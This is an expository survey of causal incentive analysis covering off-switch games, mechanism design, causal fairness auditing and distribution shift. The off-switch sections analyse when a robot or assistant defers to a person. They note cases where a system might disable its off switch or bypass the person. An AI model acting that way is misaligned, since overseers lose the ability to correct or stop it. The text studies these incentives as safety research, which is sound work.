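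A developer can look for the source of an unwanted behaviour by changing the objective and training the model again. If the behaviour depends on the reward, removing the reward should make it less common, provided training continues for long enough. Behaviour inherited from earlier training may persist, as in the MONA experiments, where the loan model hid nationality even in a run that rewarded mentioning it. An objective that neither rewards nor penalises such behaviour creates no pressure to remove it, so the developer would have to penalise it directly or change the data the model learned it from.

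## What one framework gains and loses against special models

Everitt and colleagues argue that fairness and safety researchers should share the same definitions. A theorem about response incentives then needs only one proof, whether designers apply it to race or to a shutdown button. The graphical criteria also give firm conclusions when nobody knows the exact relationships between the variables. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues pointed out that different training methods can lead to different diagrams, so designers can use the diagrams to find methods that avoid a harmful incentive.

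A model built for one problem can show what a diagram leaves open, such as how strong an incentive is, when it disappears and how other people's strategies affect it. It can also describe change over time, as performative prediction does for repeated retraining. Switching off a machine is a good test of the two approaches because researchers have studied it with both special models and causal diagrams.

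### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose worth to the person, $U_a$, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about $U_a$, which the person knows.

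Let $\pi^H(U_a)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of that worth. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\},$$

the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A person who never errs allows only good actions, so waiting is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, waiting is worth $6 - 10p$, because each error either gives up a gain of 10 or permits a loss of 10.

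| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 | Wait |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | Wait or act |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational person to decide whether it should act, and that it gains if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's worth has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of human error is a reason not to wait. The researchers accept that bypassing a person can sometimes be right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

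They also calculate the incentive for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its worth rises, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choices depend on the action's worth, and the second is what it would lose if the switch worked at random. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is less certain of the action's worth or when the person is more reliable.

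In their main model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A person allows an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. If $\beta$ is 10, the person in the illustration errs 27 per cent of the time, and the robot should wait. If the action were worth only +1 or −1, with the same probabilities, the same person would err 47.5 per cent of the time. Waiting would be worth 0.125 and acting 0.2, so the robot should act without asking.

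#### What the diagram contributes

In a causal influence diagram of the game, an arrow runs from the action's worth to the person's response. If that arrow were missing, for instance because a random timer controlled the switch, the response would carry no information about the action, and waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If the arrow is present, the response may have value of information, so there may be a reason to wait. The diagram does not show the 40 per cent threshold or the effect of the stakes.

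Even an exact value of information would differ slightly from the value of waiting for the person's decision. A robot that only heard the person's opinion could ignore bad advice, whereas a robot that waits gives the person the final say and loses utility if the person errs too often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might gain by disabling its off switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

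The framework can produce numbers, although the diagram alone cannot. A structural causal influence model with the same payoffs and a fixed rule for the person also gives $6 - 10p$. But a modeller who supplies those details has built the special model anyway, so the graphical theorems have saved very little work.

Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would then make worse choices. In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty is more harmful when the robot has more actions to choose from.

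#### Changing who knows what

Later models change one assumption at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers other kinds of human irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates a preference and the robot uses machine learning to estimate what the person wants. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain about its estimate. A learning method that ignores uncertainty could therefore lead the robot to disable its switch.

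*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows what running it is worth to both the person and the assistant.

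| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 running | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 running | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only when version 2.0 is running, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run the older code without asking and to ask only about the newer code, which raises the average to 7/4. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares, because asking would make no use of what it knows about the code.

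Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less. One might expect either change to make it defer more, since a party that knows everything relevant that the other knows can make all the decisions without loss. Letting the two communicate through a limited channel can also make the assistant defer less.

Whether the assistant asks depends on the payoffs, which the causal diagram leaves out. If running the older code on version 2.0 reduced the payoff by 4 instead of 1, the assistant's best response to the older code would be to switch itself off.

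The special models need a new analysis for each change of assumptions. Garber and colleagues still assume that asking for feedback carries no penalty, that the parties interact only once and that the person is rational. If asking reduced the payoff by 1 in the earlier illustration, waiting would beat acting only at error rates below 30 per cent. Carey and Everitt's shutdown conditions are more general, but they do not predict how often a system will defer.

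### Mechanism design

Economists have their own general theory of incentives, called mechanism design. It concerns rules and payments that lead rational people to behave as a designer wants. According to Everitt and colleagues, its central difficulty is that people have private information or preferences.

A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at 80 and faces a rival bid of 60 will pay 60 whether they bid 70, 80 or 200. If they bid below 60, they lose the painting and the gain of 20. Bidding above 80 changes the outcome only if the rival also bids more than 80, and the painting would then cost more than it is worth to them. Bidders therefore do best to bid what the painting is worth to them, although nobody can check that value.

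A causal influence diagram can show an incentive to misreport, but not which payment rule would remove it. Knowing what users privately want isn't enough to tell whether a recommender gains clicks by changing their opinions, because that depends on how posts affect the users. Everitt and colleagues observe that such causal relationships are of little interest in most of mechanism design.

Causal theories of incentives give private information a small role because they are written from the point of view of someone who builds the agent and chooses its objective. This is reasonable when the objective is a score written in code, but less convincing for a trained system whose beliefs its developers cannot observe, which makes honest reporting hard to reward.

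The off-switch game shares features with both theories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the person to a company and the robot to an employee. Unlike an employee, the robot aims only to benefit the person, so it needs no wage to cooperate. But nobody can specify in advance a reward that is right in every situation, much as a contract cannot cover every event.

### Explaining a gap that already exists

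Another general approach starts from decisions already made. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) divides an observed difference between groups into parts with different causes and connects these parts to two legal doctrines. These are disparate treatment, which concerns the use of a protected attribute such as race in a decision, and disparate impact, which concerns a neutral practice that harms a protected group. The law may excuse such a practice if it is a business necessity.

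Their model of admissions at Berkeley has two departments. Men apply to the less selective one with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5. That department admits 80 per cent of applicants and the other admits 10 per cent, regardless of gender. The gap between men's and women's overall admission rates is then $0.2 \times 0.7$, or 14 percentage points. The university's overall figures, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann used, gave a gap of 9 points. In the model, gender has no direct effect on admission, and the whole gap comes from the choice of department. But the gap would also be 14 points if men and women chose departments in the same way and the university added 14 points to every man's chance of admission, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether it comes from department choice or from a direct effect of gender.

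Some gaps also have a part that the attribute does not cause. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss courts in Broward County, Florida, that use software to predict whether people on parole will reoffend. The software was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people as high-risk. Race might affect the classification directly or through earlier offences, but the groups might also differ in age. With $a_0$ for the baseline group and $a_1$ for the other, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives this last, "spurious" part as

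$$P(y_{a_0} \mid a_1) - P(y_{a_0} \mid a_0).$$

It is the gap that would remain if everyone had the baseline attribute but kept their other background characteristics.

Someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires the effect along each kind of pathway to be zero unless business necessity justifies a nonzero effect.

For the grade predictor that uses the high school, this analysis would attribute the entire 5-point gap between racial groups to the school. It would also detect a fault that the incentive criteria miss. If a badly trained predictor subtracted 3 points from every woman's predicted grade, gender would have a direct effect of −3, even though the objective does not reward it. But Plečko and Bareinboim's method needs decisions to analyse, whereas a university can use the incentive criteria to identify potential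 problems before it trains a predictor. The incentive criteria also cover a system's influence on the world, which a method for explaining group differences does not address. A university could sensibly use the incentive criteria when choosing inputs and Plečko and Bareinboim's method when auditing results.

### When several graphs fit the data

All these theorems assume that the diagram is correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this but note that many causal relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective. The recommender's designers know that clicks determine its score because they defined the score, but they can't tell from the program whether opinions affect clicks.

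Suppose posts affect both opinions and clicks, and users with extreme opinions click more. Their opinions may make them click, or clicking may expose them to articles that change their opinions. If the records do not show which came first, causal graphs with either direction fit the data. The criterion indicates an instrumental control incentive on opinions only in the graph where opinions affect clicks, because the other graph has no path from opinions to clicks.

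Choosing the wrong graph can reverse a decision. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives one treatment to its oldest patients and another to everyone else. With one choice of numbers in the model, none of the oldest patients recover, compared with 37.5 per cent of the others. Yet 40 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone received the first treatment, and only 30 per cent if everyone received the second. The records are misleading because age affects both treatment and recovery.

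Park and Lee study agents that learn by trial and error which variables to intervene on. When an agent knows only a set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences, their algorithm keeps every set of interventions that could be optimal in at least one of those graphs. An analyst could similarly rule out an incentive only if no graph that fits the data allows it. The incentive to change opinions would then remain possible until an experiment settled the direction of the arrow. Park and Lee do not study incentive criteria, so this extension still needs its own theorems.

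To predict the harm a system will cause, an analyst needs to know both the causal structure the system optimises and the true one, which can differ. In the experiments of Langlois and Everitt, what an algorithm learned depended on the structure it optimised. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the environment's true causal model from an agent's partial diagram of it, and note that most researchers assume without comment that the two match.

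Sometimes a rough graph is enough. Plečko and Bareinboim's "standard fairness model" sorts variables into a protected attribute, an outcome, background variables that the attribute does not affect, and intermediate variables that it may affect. In the Florida case, gender and age are background variables, while juvenile offences, earlier offences and the charge are intermediate. The analyst need not know how the intermediate variables affect one another, but cannot separate an effect through juvenile offences from one through the charge. The basic version also assumes that no hidden causes connect the groups, except between the attribute and the background variables.

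### Between yes or no and an exact number

Graphical criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and calculating exact strengths requires more information than most designers have. Bounds on those strengths may be enough to make a decision.

Park and Lee derive bounds of this kind by combining causal assumptions with data from other environments, and their agent uses them to avoid trying inferior actions. In the off-switch illustration, suppose evidence from other workplaces shows that supervisors err between 10 and 30 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth between 3 and 5, which is more than the 2 from acting. If the range were 30 to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth between 1 and 3, which could be more or less than acting, so the designer would need better evidence.

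*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies the same method to fairness when the data do not determine a counterfactual effect exactly. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that observational data are less likely to determine an effect the more fine-grained it is. Bounds on the strength of an instrumental control incentive may therefore be wide, since its definition relies on nested counterfactuals.

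### When the relationships change

Another admitted weakness of causal diagrams is that they cannot easily express relationships that change over time. For example, a user who realises that the recommender benefits from agitating users may stop clicking when agitated. The arrow from opinions to clicks then disappears, and the designer needs a new diagram.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) builds on causal influence diagrams to plan for changes in the environment. The model repeats a diagram over time and treats a change as an intervention on one of the diagram's mechanisms. For example, a delivery rover that learned to drive in a temperate city might now work where the ground has less friction. The rover cannot observe the change directly, so it keeps a joint estimate of its current state and of which change has occurred, and updates it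 after each observation.

In their main theorem, Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, despite the unknown change, the best value over any finite number of steps is made of linear pieces, so standard planning algorithms can use it. For example, suppose a fast route is worth 10 on normal ground and 0 on slippery ground, while a slow route is always worth 4. If the ground is slippery with probability $q$, the fast route is worth $10 - 10q$ and is better when $q$ is below 0.6. The value of the best choice is the higher of these two straight lines at each $q$.

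Observing a change in probabilities may not reveal exactly what happened. For example, a fair coin might now show heads three-quarters of the time. Perhaps half of all tails have become heads, or perhaps all tails have become heads and half of all heads have become tails. Both changes produce the same probabilities but affect individual tosses differently.

The work is theoretical and gives no criteria for incentives, and the planner has to start with a set of possible changes. The work might still help an analyst represent several versions of a diagram at once and examine the incentives under each.

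### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Even a correct diagram depends on what the designer chose to measure. Suppose opinions lie on a scale from −10 to 10, and half of a recommender's users start at −1 and half at +1. Neutral posts leave them there, while polarising posts move them to −5 and +5. Users click on 50 per cent of posts when their opinion is one point from zero and 80 per cent when it is five points away.

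If the designer records only the users' average opinion, that average is zero whichever posts they see. The diagram then has no arrow from posts to average opinion, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the average. If the designer records each user's opinion, a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, and there is an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Both results are correct for their variables, but a designer who wanted to protect users and looked only at the average would be wrongly reassured.

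A coarser variable can also cause a false alarm. If posts affect users' moods but only their fixed interests affect clicks, no path runs from posts through mood to clicks. Combining mood and interests into a single "state of mind" variable creates such a path, and the criterion flags it. If the recommender also observes the interests before choosing posts, the combined variable is both a cause and an effect of the decision, which creates a cycle that the framework does not allow.

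Averages can make the direction of causation ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an abstract example that fits a company with two regions. In the north, advertising increases sales, while in the south, higher sales lead to a larger advertising budget. A manager who changes advertising in the north will conclude that average advertising drives average sales, and one who changes sales in the south will conclude that average sales drive average advertising.

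The paper cites a condition for avoiding this problem. All detailed changes that produce the same change in a coarse variable should have the same effect on the other coarse variables. Average opinion fails this condition because users with opinions of −1 and +1 click less than users with opinions of −5 and +5, although both pairs average 0.

Checking the condition can take many experiments. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes a shortcut for merging the values of a single variable. The researcher uses observational data to group values that predict the same outcomes, then runs one experiment for each group instead of one for each value. This is valid except in rare cases where the probabilities are finely balanced.

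Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for deciding which variables affect the value of others. Once a variable's direct effects are known, its value should not depend on anything else except, possibly, its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. A patient's risk factor for that reaction matters to a doctor's assessment of the drug only when the doctor does not know whether the reaction will occur.

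The rule requires the diagram to include every effect shared by any two of its variables. For example, someone may value orange juice without regard to their medication until they learn that the two together cause an unpleasant side effect. The side effect then belongs in the diagram, and Vassend's method shows which parts of the valuation need to change. He also proposes an algorithm that builds influence diagrams from causal information.

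The rule is most useful when the utility represents what a person values, as in the off-switch game. When the utility is a score written in code, designers can read its inputs from the program. In both cases Vassend starts from the causal graph and the basic variables, so a designer who began with average opinion could follow the rule perfectly and still miss the polarisation.
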